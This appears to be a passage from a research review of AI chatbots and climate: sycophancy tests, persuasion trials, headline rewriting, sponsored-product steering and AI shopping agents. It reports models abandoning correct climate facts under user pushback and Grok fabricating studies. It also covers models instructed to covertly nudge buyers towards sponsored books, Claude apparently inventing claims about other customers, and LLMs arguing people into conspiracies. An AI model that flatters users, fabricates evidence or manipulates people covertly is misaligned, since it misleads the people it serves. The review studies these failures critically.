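Users can influence a chatbot's answers without objecting to them. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), the campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with two invented users. One had conventional views and the other had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19. The Nerve, a news site with early access to the findings, reports that answers varied wildly with the information the chatbot had about the user. Grok, xAI's chatbot, called people who attend UN climate conferences "globalist parasites" and made up studies. ChatGPT added warnings and Meta AI treated the two users alike, according to Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025).

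This resembles the shifts that Kunkel and colleagues found when they gave models a professional role, but here the change included false statements. Meta AI's result suggests that a developer can prevent it. Two invented users are too few to estimate how often chatbots tailor climate answers. Grok's behaviour also may not have come entirely from the user's profile. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* had reported in May 2025 that Grok promoted fringe climate views when asked simply whether climate change was an urgent threat. Some of the difference between chatbots may therefore reflect how their developers tuned them.

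*EcoEval*, by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, measures several of these failures separately. It tests whether a model gives correct information and corrects users' misconceptions, whether it avoids fabricating climate content, and whether it expresses balanced sentiment about climate policy. The eight commercial models tested varied substantially in sycophancy, in how readily they generated misinformation, and in policy sentiment.

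The separate scores are useful because a chatbot can pass one check and fail another. It might correct a user who thinks the sun is causing global warming, then write that user a fake news article blaming the sun. The article could do more harm than a bad answer, since other people may read it without seeing the correction.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

*EcoEval* looks for balance on policy, where informed people disagree about what to do, but balance would be a fault in an answer about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses the term "false balance" for presenting a settled question as a two-sided debate, and describes it as the natural way for a sycophantic model to back away from the correct answer on such questions. A model that tells a sceptic "scientists have a range of views" hasn't endorsed a false claim, so a test that counts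 only outright reversals would miss this.

Deferring to users can be more reasonable when they are expressing a preference. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, models endorsed users' personal choices in 77% of conversations, and many of those endorsements may have been sensible. If a householder rejects a heat pump because they are moving next year, that is relevant, and the chatbot should probably change its recommendation. It would have less reason to change if the householder just repeated "I want gas" more firmly, but even then it would be deferring to the person paying for the boiler.

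Many real objections mix factual claims with preferences or value judgements. Someone might say, "Heat pumps don't work below freezing, so I want gas." A good answer would explain that heat pumps do work below freezing, though less efficiently, and leave the choice to the householder. TechCentral.ie lists the claim that climate action is too expensive among increasingly common misleading narratives. That claim combines a cost estimate, which evidence can support or undermine, with a judgement about what is worth paying for. A chatbot should defend a sound estimate when a user pushes back, but it has no comparable reason to insist on the judgement. Researchers who score such conversations for agreement alone would count some good answers as sycophantic.

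### Scripts and real conversations

Scripted disagreement lets researchers put every model through the same objections. The UCL test therefore gives good evidence that the models it tested could abandon correct climate facts under pressure that any user could apply without technical skill. It can't show how often this happens in real use, because the researchers scripted every user to object.

Suppose that one user in 20 disputes a correct climate answer once. This figure is invented, and the UCL test doesn't provide a real one. At the rate estimated above, about 1.5% of conversations would end with a reversal. The reversals would affect a small share of all users but a large share of sceptics, who are the most likely to object and perhaps the ones for whom a correct answer matters most.

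The UCL test also challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would score well but be frustrating to use. Real users sometimes catch a chatbot's mistakes, and error rates of 10% to 20% on facts give them many chances to do so. A fairer test would also challenge wrong answers and reward models for correcting them.

A script can't reproduce how people react, either. A real person might accept the first reply, ask for a source or get bored. Someone who says "I don't think that's right" and sees the chatbot reverse itself might feel vindicated or decide that it will agree with anything.

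Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for their own behaviour. These experiments concerned people's conduct towards each other, so they don't show whether climate sceptics become more convinced of their views when a chatbot gives way on carbon dioxide, but similar experiments could test this.

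## How conversations with AI change climate beliefs and intentions

In the sycophancy tests, a scripted user tried to change a model's answer, whereas in other experiments a model tries to change a real person's mind. People who doubt climate science usually move towards the model's position, but often only slightly, and much of the change fades within weeks. It is less clear whether they also behave differently, because most climate trials measure what people intend to do rather than what they actually do.

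### How a dialogue trial works

Most trials with sceptics follow similar steps. A participant writes down a reservation about climate change, such as "the climate has always changed", and rates how strongly they believe it. The software instructs an LLM to address this reservation, and the model replies with facts chosen for it. It might explain that the sun's output has not risen during the recent decades of warming. The participant writes back, perhaps with a new doubt about volcanoes, and the model answers that too. After about three rounds, the participant rates the original reservation again and answers questions about what they would be willing to do. Some researchers repeat the questions weeks later.

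Researchers also randomly assign some participants to a control group, which typically chats with the model about an unrelated topic. People's ratings drift between two surveys even when nobody has argued with them, so researchers use the control group to subtract that drift. The table uses invented ratings out of 100.

| | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the reservation | 80 | 62 | 71 |
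| Irrelevant conversation | 80 | 77 | 77 |

The effect is the gap between the two rows, which is 15 points right after the conversation and 6 points a month later, so researchers would report that 40% of the effect persisted.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes how more than 3,000 people talked to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in late 2021 and early 2022. They discussed either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who agreed least with climate science moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale, although the least supportive quarter of participants also liked the chatbot least. The 6% comes from comparing answers before and after the chat. People selected for very low scores tend to score a little higher the next time anyway, so GPT-3 may not have caused all of the change. A control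 group helps separate the two effects.

### Answering one objection at a time

Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, first asked people for their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worrying about the economic consequences of climate policies (8%). This spread is a good reason to tailor messages to each person. A leaflet about natural causes would miss the main concern of 85% of these people, and someone who feels overwhelmed presumably already accepts that the problem is real.

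Czarnek and colleagues randomly divided the 1,947 people who gave a reservation into three groups. One group discussed the reservation with an LLM, and another discussed an irrelevant topic. The third had the irrelevant conversation and then read a fixed message about the scientific consensus, a standard method in climate communication. The LLM substantially weakened people's conviction in their reservation, while the consensus message had no significant effect. Republicans' conviction also weakened, though less than that of Democrats and independents. Roughly 35% to 40% of the LLM's effect remained after a month.

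The effect on general climate attitudes was small, however. The LLM was instructed to argue only against the reservation, so that was probably the easiest thing to change. A person can give up the claim about natural causes and stay almost as doubtful overall. The LLM still did better than the consensus message on the general measures, most clearly on willingness to make sacrifices and on donations to a climate charity. The donations are important because few climate trials measure behaviour.

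Tailoring may not explain the whole difference, because the LLM group also received several replies full of facts while the other group read one fixed message. A stricter test would give some participants just as many facts, but in response to someone else's reservation.

Czarnek and colleagues also found that the model mostly presented facts, and that it tried to evoke positive emotions and make climate change feel less distant. It rarely appealed to people's values or cited sources from their own social group, and beliefs changed less when it did. Such appeals may backfire, or the model may have used them on the people whom facts had failed to move.

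Hornsey and colleagues got weaker results in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (2025). In their first experiment, 949 climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT and became slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more inclined to act. A second experiment with 333 people found similar effects, along with modest gains in policy support. The effect on scepticism differed between the two experiments and did not last. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six did not increase the effects.

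*Addressing climate action misperceptions with generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) gives two details that help to explain the contrast. Hornsey's team compared the conversation with reading a press release about a climate science report, which is a harder comparison to beat than a chat about something irrelevant. The effect in Hornsey's study also disappeared within two weeks, whereas more than a third of the effect in Czarnek's trial lasted a month. The participants also differed, as Hornsey's team recruited sceptics while Czarnek's sample included people who were worried but overwhelmed and may have welcomed an argument for acting.

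*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,405 people who held anti-wind-farm beliefs. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT reduced agreement with misinformation and increased policy support. But some of the effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than fixed text. Fact-checkers found no clear case of the chatbot introducing misinformation.

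Reading a fixed text can also change beliefs about climate change. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave sceptics one newspaper article and analysed 935 responses. Belief in the urgency of climate change rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with reading an unrelated article. An overall index that also included policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.07, and the change in beliefs accounted for most of that. A chatbot that produces a small change in belief may therefore have no more effect than a decent article.

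### People who are already worried

Remshard and her co-authors studied a different problem, which is that people who worry about climate change often misjudge which actions cut emissions most. They may recycle carefully but never think about their heating, for example. The researchers recruited 1,201 Americans in the "Alarmed" category of a standard survey and randomly assigned about 300 to each of four groups. The first group talked to a version of GPT-4.1 that had a list of climate actions and their impacts, plus the user's answers to questions on topics such as home ownership and driving. It had instructions, for instance, not to promote heat pumps to people who didn't own their home. The second group talked to plain GPT-4.1, the third searched the web through a version of Google without AI summaries, and the fourth did nothing.

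Participants then ranked 14 actions by impact, and Remshard and colleagues measured how many places each action was from its correct position. They also asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to take the high-impact actions open to them.

| Condition | Average ranking error (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate model | 4.01 | 3.56 |
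| Plain model | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The personalised model did best on both measures, but by small margins. It produced significantly better rankings than the plain model or no help, though not significantly better than web search. It also produced significantly stronger intentions than web search, but its 0.16-point advantage over no help narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the conditions changed support for climate policies, which was already about 85 out of 100.

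Nobody's rankings were good. Someone who put the 14 actions in random order would be wrong by an average of

(14² − 1) / (3 × 14) ≈ 4.6 places

so people who had no help were only about 0.4 of a place better than chance, and those who used the personalised model were about 0.6 better. Part of the trouble may lie in the test. It compares everyone with one standard ranking, while the personalised model tried to tell each person what would work for them. A tenant without a car could learn something useful about diet and flights and still put heat pumps in the wrong place.

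Remshard and her co-authors conclude that chatbots in general, including the plain one, may be good at motivating people, but their figures give this little support. The plain model's score for intentions did not differ significantly from the personalised model's, and was only 0.03 of a point above doing nothing. With differences this small, the lack of a significant difference between the two chatbots doesn't show that both work.

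Better rankings also did not explain the personalised group's stronger intentions, so the chatbot may have motivated people in some way other than teaching them about impacts, perhaps by suggesting things they could manage. The trial can't show whether personalisation or the added climate knowledge made the difference, because the same group received both. It also had no follow-up.

Personalised chatbots can fail to persuade people. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to persuade 1,200 Americans to use less single-use plastic and care more about the climate. Some read a fixed statement, some talked to a standard chatbot and some talked to a personalised one. The researchers also varied the style of persuasion. People barely changed their answers. Remshard and her co-authors add that the personalised chatbot left people with weaker intentions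 than the fixed statement did.

One possible reason is that this chatbot spent the first two of its five rounds asking about things like age and hobbies, which left less time for the argument. It is also hard to tell from a person's hobbies which of their habits cause emissions. Car ownership, which Remshard's team used, is more relevant.

Doudkin and colleagues ran the same experiment with an LLM playing each participant. Support for climate policy rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5 among simulated copies of them and 10 among invented characters. A company that tested its climate chatbot only on simulated users could therefore overestimate the chatbot's effect on real users.

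### Getting sceptics to read at all

People were paid to take part in all these experiments. Elsewhere, a sceptic can just end the conversation, and the Wisconsin study suggests that the people least convinced about climate change enjoy such conversations least. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) tried to get sceptics to engage in the first place by having an LLM rewrite the headlines of climate articles.

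The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3 for headlines that were true to the article but did not contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. For example, "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". The model then checked whether its headline was misleading and, if so, wrote another.

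That check was not enough. The researchers started with 58 articles and dropped 11 because the new headlines hadn't changed what a separate group of sceptics expected from the articles. A professional fact-checker then rejected the headlines for 19 of the remaining 47 as not relevant or accurate enough. The standard was deliberately high, but a news site that published Llama's headlines without an editor would have run many that this fact-checker rejected.

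The researchers put the remaining 28 articles in an imitation social media feed for 2,000 Americans, of whom 469 were sceptics. Participants voted headlines up or down and bookmarked ten to read later. Rewriting raised sceptics' upvotes by 11 percentage points and their bookmarks by 7. The effect was significantly larger for sceptics than for people who accept climate science, as the researchers had predicted. Among sceptics alone, only the increase in upvotes was statistically significant.

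Readers might feel tricked if they click on a story about birds and find one about climate change. To test for this, Bago and colleagues had each participant read one climate article they had bookmarked, then asked whether they regretted the choice, trusted the article or wanted to reverse their vote. The rewritten headlines had no significant overall effect on any of these, but two of the four analyses of regret suggested that sceptics were more likely to regret a bookmark after seeing one. The researchers think the softer headlines may have led sceptics to gloomier articles than they would otherwise have chosen.

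Reading an article moved people's climate beliefs towards the scientific consensus by between 0.8 and 2.7 points out of 100. The effect was the same with old and new headlines, so rewriting headlines can help only by attracting more readers. If seven more sceptics in every 100 read an article and each moved by 2.7 points, the average across all 100 would rise by about 0.2 points. A single rewritten headline would therefore change average beliefs very little, but a news site publishes thousands of headlines, and nobody has tested the effect of rewriting them for a year.

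The bird headline is accurate, but it works partly by leaving out the subject that the reader wants to avoid, which also raises a question of honesty. The researchers acknowledge that people could see such efforts as manipulative, and a sceptic who discovered them could reasonably complain.

### What makes a model persuasive

Experiments on politics in general are much larger than the climate trials and can compare methods of persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. With a 51% increase, a conversation that would have moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15.

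Personalisation and larger models mattered less. Lead researcher Kobi Hackenburg explains in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge ones. Groups on either side of the climate debate therefore don't need a leading AI company's help to build a persuasive chatbot.

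The training and instructions made models more persuasive by getting them to use more information, but also made them less accurate. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to correct climate misconceptions. The models in UNESCO's tests already made many mistakes when weighing evidence, and training a model to persuade may lead it to make more.

A later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public then had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI model. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more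 than the debaters did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI's advantage over these coached debaters disappeared when it had to write messages as short as theirs and take as long to write them.

Speed apparently matters because it allows a model to make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

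These results suggest that the chatbot in Czarnek's experiment may have beaten the consensus message largely because it said more. But that can't be the only reason, since Hornsey's team found no benefit from doubling the number of rounds. The facts that matter may come early, or people may stop taking in new ones.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded in this study, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, it is unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

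### When the model argues against climate action

In all the climate conversations above, the model argued for climate science, wind farms or greener behaviour. Trials in which a model argues against climate action seem to be very rare, so the size of the opposite effect must largely be inferred.

The closest evidence on false beliefs comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The LLMs could argue people into such theories as well as out of them. Climate denial often includes a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that scientists fake data for grants, so LLMs could probably argue some people into it too.

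Fixed messages against climate science can also increase scepticism. In an experiment in *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, people who read a denialist text scored 2.96 on a scale of climate scepticism, compared with 2.66 for people who read about a volcano. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the same size as the newspaper article's effect in the opposite direction.

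However, a model could argue against climate action without lying. It could accurately tell a householder about the price of a heat pump, the weeks of disruption and a neighbour's noisy unit, but leave out the grant. The political experiments are a better guide to this kind of argument than the conspiracy ones, and they give no obvious reason to expect one side of a policy dispute to be much less persuasive than the other. Developers could train their models to refuse to make such arguments, but that would be hard to justify when a user asks for the case against a tax.

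Suspicion of AI gives people some protection against being persuaded by it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing for economists' consensus views when people thought it was politically biased. Suspicion also makes accurate arguments less persuasive, since a climate sceptic who believes that chatbots lean left has a reason to dismiss a correct explanation of the greenhouse effect.

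### From intention to action

People can tell a researcher that they will probably install a heat pump without having taken any step towards it, and the UK energy ministry's survey found a wide gap between such plans and the heating people actually had. Remshard's team had little alternative to asking about intentions, because few participants would replace their heating during a study, and a survey is too short to show whether someone follows a vegetarian diet.

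Beliefs are an even less reliable guide to what people will do. ScienceUpFirst's *Registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* summarises an experiment with 13,000 Americans in which written climate messages changed beliefs but did not increase donations to environmental causes. The conversations in Czarnek's study did increase donations, which suggests dialogue may work better, though this is only one result.

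The best evidence on AI and behaviour comes from outside climate research. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. People also gave more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

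The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is practically zero. The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. That warning is probably right, but 15 data points can't rule out a relationship. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

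The pattern among tactics is more convincing. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to gain signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the tactics raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among people who did. If the same is true for climate, a chatbot may ease a sceptic's doubts without leading them to act, or lead a worried homeowner to act without changing their beliefs. Surveys of belief could therefore underestimate AI's effect on behaviour as well as exaggerate it.

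The result was similar for donations. In the final experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, either an AI model or a professional fundraiser asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

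People could sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus within minutes of the conversation, at little or no expense. A new heating system costs thousands of pounds, and most people wait until the old one fails. If a chatbot persuades a householder of the merits of heat pumps in May and the boiler breaks down the following January, the decay in these experiments suggests that little of the effect will be left. The same conversation on the morning of the breakdown would have a better chance of influencing the choice, because the householder would have to decide before the effect faded. But a cold house and the option of having a gas boiler installed within days would make the householder harder to persuade.

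## How AI assistants and recommendations change purchases

Buying a car or a boiler commits a household to years of fuel use. An AI shopping assistant can influence the purchase by choosing which products to show, ranking them, explaining them, or buying one on the user's behalf. The explanation seems to matter far more than the ranking when people make the final choice, but the ranking matters a great deal when software makes it.

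### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive either the book or $1, whichever they preferred. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

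Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which fetched five books at a time. In the simplest chat version, the sponsored book came first but every book kept its neutral catalogue description. In the persuasive version, the researchers told the model to nudge people towards the sponsored book. A second experiment two weeks later added a version with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another in which the researchers told the model to hide its intent.

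| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

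Switching from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the model to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat. The model therefore persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Results did not differ significantly among the five LLMs.

The models praised almost every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose one when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose when to use these tactics, so the tactics may not have caused people's choices. Outright false claims were rare, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the steering. Heating advice could work the same way if an assistant praised a boiler for a paragraph and then wrote only "heat pump: lower emissions, may need larger radiators".

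The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the true reduction could be from nothing to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave roughly half of participants choosing a sponsored book.

Hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored book sales by about 20 points but made the persuasion very hard to spot. Only 14.6% of the people in that version reported any bias. The hidden version still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

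Participants then chose between their book and the $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion versions. That is roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest.

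### From free books to boilers

About two-thirds of the participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue of books that cost $7.40 on average. Many of them can't have cared much which book they chose, so they were probably easy to persuade. Car buyers usually care more about which car they buy. They have a budget, take a test drive and may have wanted a particular model for years.

The participants also had little other information, because the researchers asked them not to look the books up online, whereas a householder can get a second quote or ask a neighbour. All five books matched the reader's request, so the sponsored one was rarely a bad choice, but the wrong heating system could be an expensive mistake that lasts 15 years.

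Other differences make boiler buyers more vulnerable. Most people know what they like to read, but few can judge whether a heat pump is the right size for their house. They also buy heating systems too rarely to learn from experience, and often in a hurry. A real advertiser would also aim its offers at likely buyers, whereas the experiment picked sponsored books at random.

The 61% figure is therefore a poor estimate for boilers or cars, where the true effect could be higher or lower. The finding that wording matters more than placement is more likely to apply to them, since faint praise works on any product buyers can't easily judge.

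Models will also steer users towards more expensive choices. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. The test had no human subjects, so it can't show how many people would have bought the flight. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested short prompts that users can type to counter this steering, which help only those who suspect they need them. The best prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models.

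### Ranking by carbon

A shop can also use its rankings to favour low-carbon products. The simplest rule is

score = relevance − λ × carbon footprint

where relevance is the recommender's estimate of how well a product suits the shopper, and λ (lambda) sets how much the footprint counts. The footprint is the greenhouse gas emissions from making, using and disposing of the product. Both quantities run from 0 to 1 to make them comparable. The figures below are invented.

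| Laptop | Relevance | Footprint | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Standard | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Refurbished | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

When λ = 0, the gaming laptop ranks first. Once λ passes 0.25, the standard laptop ranks above it, because its relevance is only 0.10 lower than the gaming laptop's while its footprint is 0.40 lower. Above about 0.67, the refurbished laptop ranks first, even though it has the lowest relevance score.

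Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, tested a close variant that multiplies relevance by (1 − λ), using Amazon review histories from three product categories. For each user, a recommender picked 100 products and the formula reordered them to produce a top ten, which no shopper saw. The researchers call their measure of success "engagement", but it is predictive accuracy, meaning how near the top the list placed a product that the person later reviewed.

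They then measured how far the average footprint of the top ten could fall if accuracy dropped by no more than 5%. For home and kitchen goods, the footprint fell by more than 80% with all three recommenders they tried. For electronics, the reduction ranged from 7.6% to 86.3%. The recommender with the smallest reduction was also the most accurate to begin with, so shops whose recommenders are already accurate may have less room to cut carbon.

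Cutting the footprint of a recommendation list by 86% does not necessarily cut emissions from shopping by 86%, because the formula can replace a product with one that serves a different purpose. For example, it can lower the average by ranking phone cables above televisions, but someone who needs a television will scroll past the cables. Comparing televisions only with other televisions would give a smaller but more believable saving.

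The footprints are also estimates, because few products have published ones. Vestrum and colleagues used a small LLM to make the estimates, and for each one they gave it five similar products with known footprints. In tests on ordinary consumer products, half of its errors were larger than about 59 kg.

Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026) found in *Eco-Amazon* that larger models were better at ranking products by footprint than at estimating exact footprints. They checked two models against official figures for 159 products. OpenAI's o3-mini estimated a Dell monitor's footprint at 233 kg, when the official figure was 541 kg. But its ranking of electronics had a correlation of about 0.93 with the official ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. For clothing, the correlation was only about 0.51. The model also gave the exact official figure for a pair of Levi's jeans, 33.40 kg, which suggests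 it had seen that figure in training. Products without a published footprint may be harder to rank.

Even accurate rankings may not change purchases much. In the bookshop experiment, putting sponsored books first had little effect, though people could still see the other books. Carbon ranking can push a product off the first page, which is probably a stronger influence, but only a trial with real shoppers could show how strong.

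### Wording the greener option

LLMs can also write an explanation for each recommendation. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 529 people, who chose either an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. Each person saw four options that fitted their stated preferences equally well. Two of the four had a green feature (sustainable packaging for the coffee, an environmental certificate for the hotel).

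When the explanations covered only the person's preferences, 51% chose a green option, about what chance would produce. Plainly naming the green feature and adding a badge brought the share to 54%, not a significant increase. The share was 69% when the explanations described a benefit, such as less landfill waste from recyclable packaging, and 67% when they mentioned that other customers had chosen the product for its green feature.

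Describing the benefit multiplied the odds of a green choice by 2.4, and mentioning other customers multiplied them by 1.9, after adjusting for age, environmental values and other differences. That means 16 to 18 more people in every 100 chose a green option. The effect was similar for coffee and hotels, and people found the choice easier with either wording.

The study's design made green options easy to choose, because the researchers hid prices and real brands, matched the options closely and asked people to choose without buying anything. A sentence about landfill can sway a choice between two equally good coffees, but it may be much less likely to persuade someone to buy a heat pump that costs thousands of pounds more than a gas boiler.

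Some of the explanations may also have been dishonest. The researchers told Claude to describe what similar customers "actually did", but gave it only the person's preferences and the product's attributes. Without purchase records, Claude presumably invented claims such as that many guests in the area had picked a hotel for its certificate. The researchers' fact-check passed 99.2% of the explanations, but it only compared the environmental claims with the products' attributes and did not test the claims about other customers.

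Descriptions can also overstate benefits. One explanation said that a hotel's certificate meant it was "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", but a certificate is weak evidence of that. A shop that made only claims it could prove might therefore get a smaller effect than Halimeh and colleagues did.

### A grade for both options

Simply disclosing energy ratings worked much better in an experiment on choosing AI models. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 UK workers to choose between two AI models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. When they also saw an energy label from A to G, with a B for the three-star model and an F for the five-star model, 39.3% chose the three-star model.

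The results may differ from those for coffee and hotels because the energy label graded both options. Someone who picked the five-star model had to accept an F for energy, whereas the coffee buyers learned only that two products had better packaging and saw nothing bad about the others. The AI models were also free, so choosing the greener one cost no money.

Participants chose between an "efficient" and a "powerful" model, both of which were GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the "efficient" model gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, compared with 6.00 from those who chose the "powerful" one. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which lower expectations lead to a worse experience. That is plausible, but because participants picked their own model, those who chose the efficient one may have been harder to please for other reasons. Assigning people to a model at random would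 separate the two explanations.

If the effect is real, it matters for heating too. An assistant that presents a heat pump as a sacrifice for the planet might persuade someone to buy it, but the buyer might then blame the heat pump whenever their home feels cold.

The researchers also looked for rebound, which is extra consumption that cancels part of a saving. People who had chosen the efficient model might have felt free to use it more. They did not write significantly longer prompts or more of them, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest rebound.

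### When the assistant does the buying

Some assistants can complete a purchase themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how such shopping agents choose. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, then asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person. The products ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and tags to estimate how each affected the models' choices.

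The table shows how the chance of selection changes for a product that starts at 10%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A "Sponsored" tag made the agents slightly less likely to choose a product, while the shop's own endorsement made them much more likely to choose it. Human book buyers barely reacted to sponsorship labels, but they were also hearing from a model instructed to sell, whereas the shopping agents worked for the buyer and saw only the listing.

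A product's position on the page had a large effect on whether the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which remained when they read a plain ranked list instead of a web page.

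All three models favoured lower prices, but they sometimes missed a better deal. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time. Based on the researchers' estimates, a 10% price increase would lower a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 8.3% and 8.7%.

This could count against efficient appliances, which often cost more to buy and less to run. An agent that compares purchase prices and ignores electricity bills would tend to choose a washing machine that is worse for both the household and the climate. The agents' strong response to "Overall Pick" suggests that they might also give a visible energy grade a lot of weight, but Allouah and colleagues did not test energy labels. When the researchers told agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it, so a user's instruction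 to minimise lifetime cost or emissions may work too.

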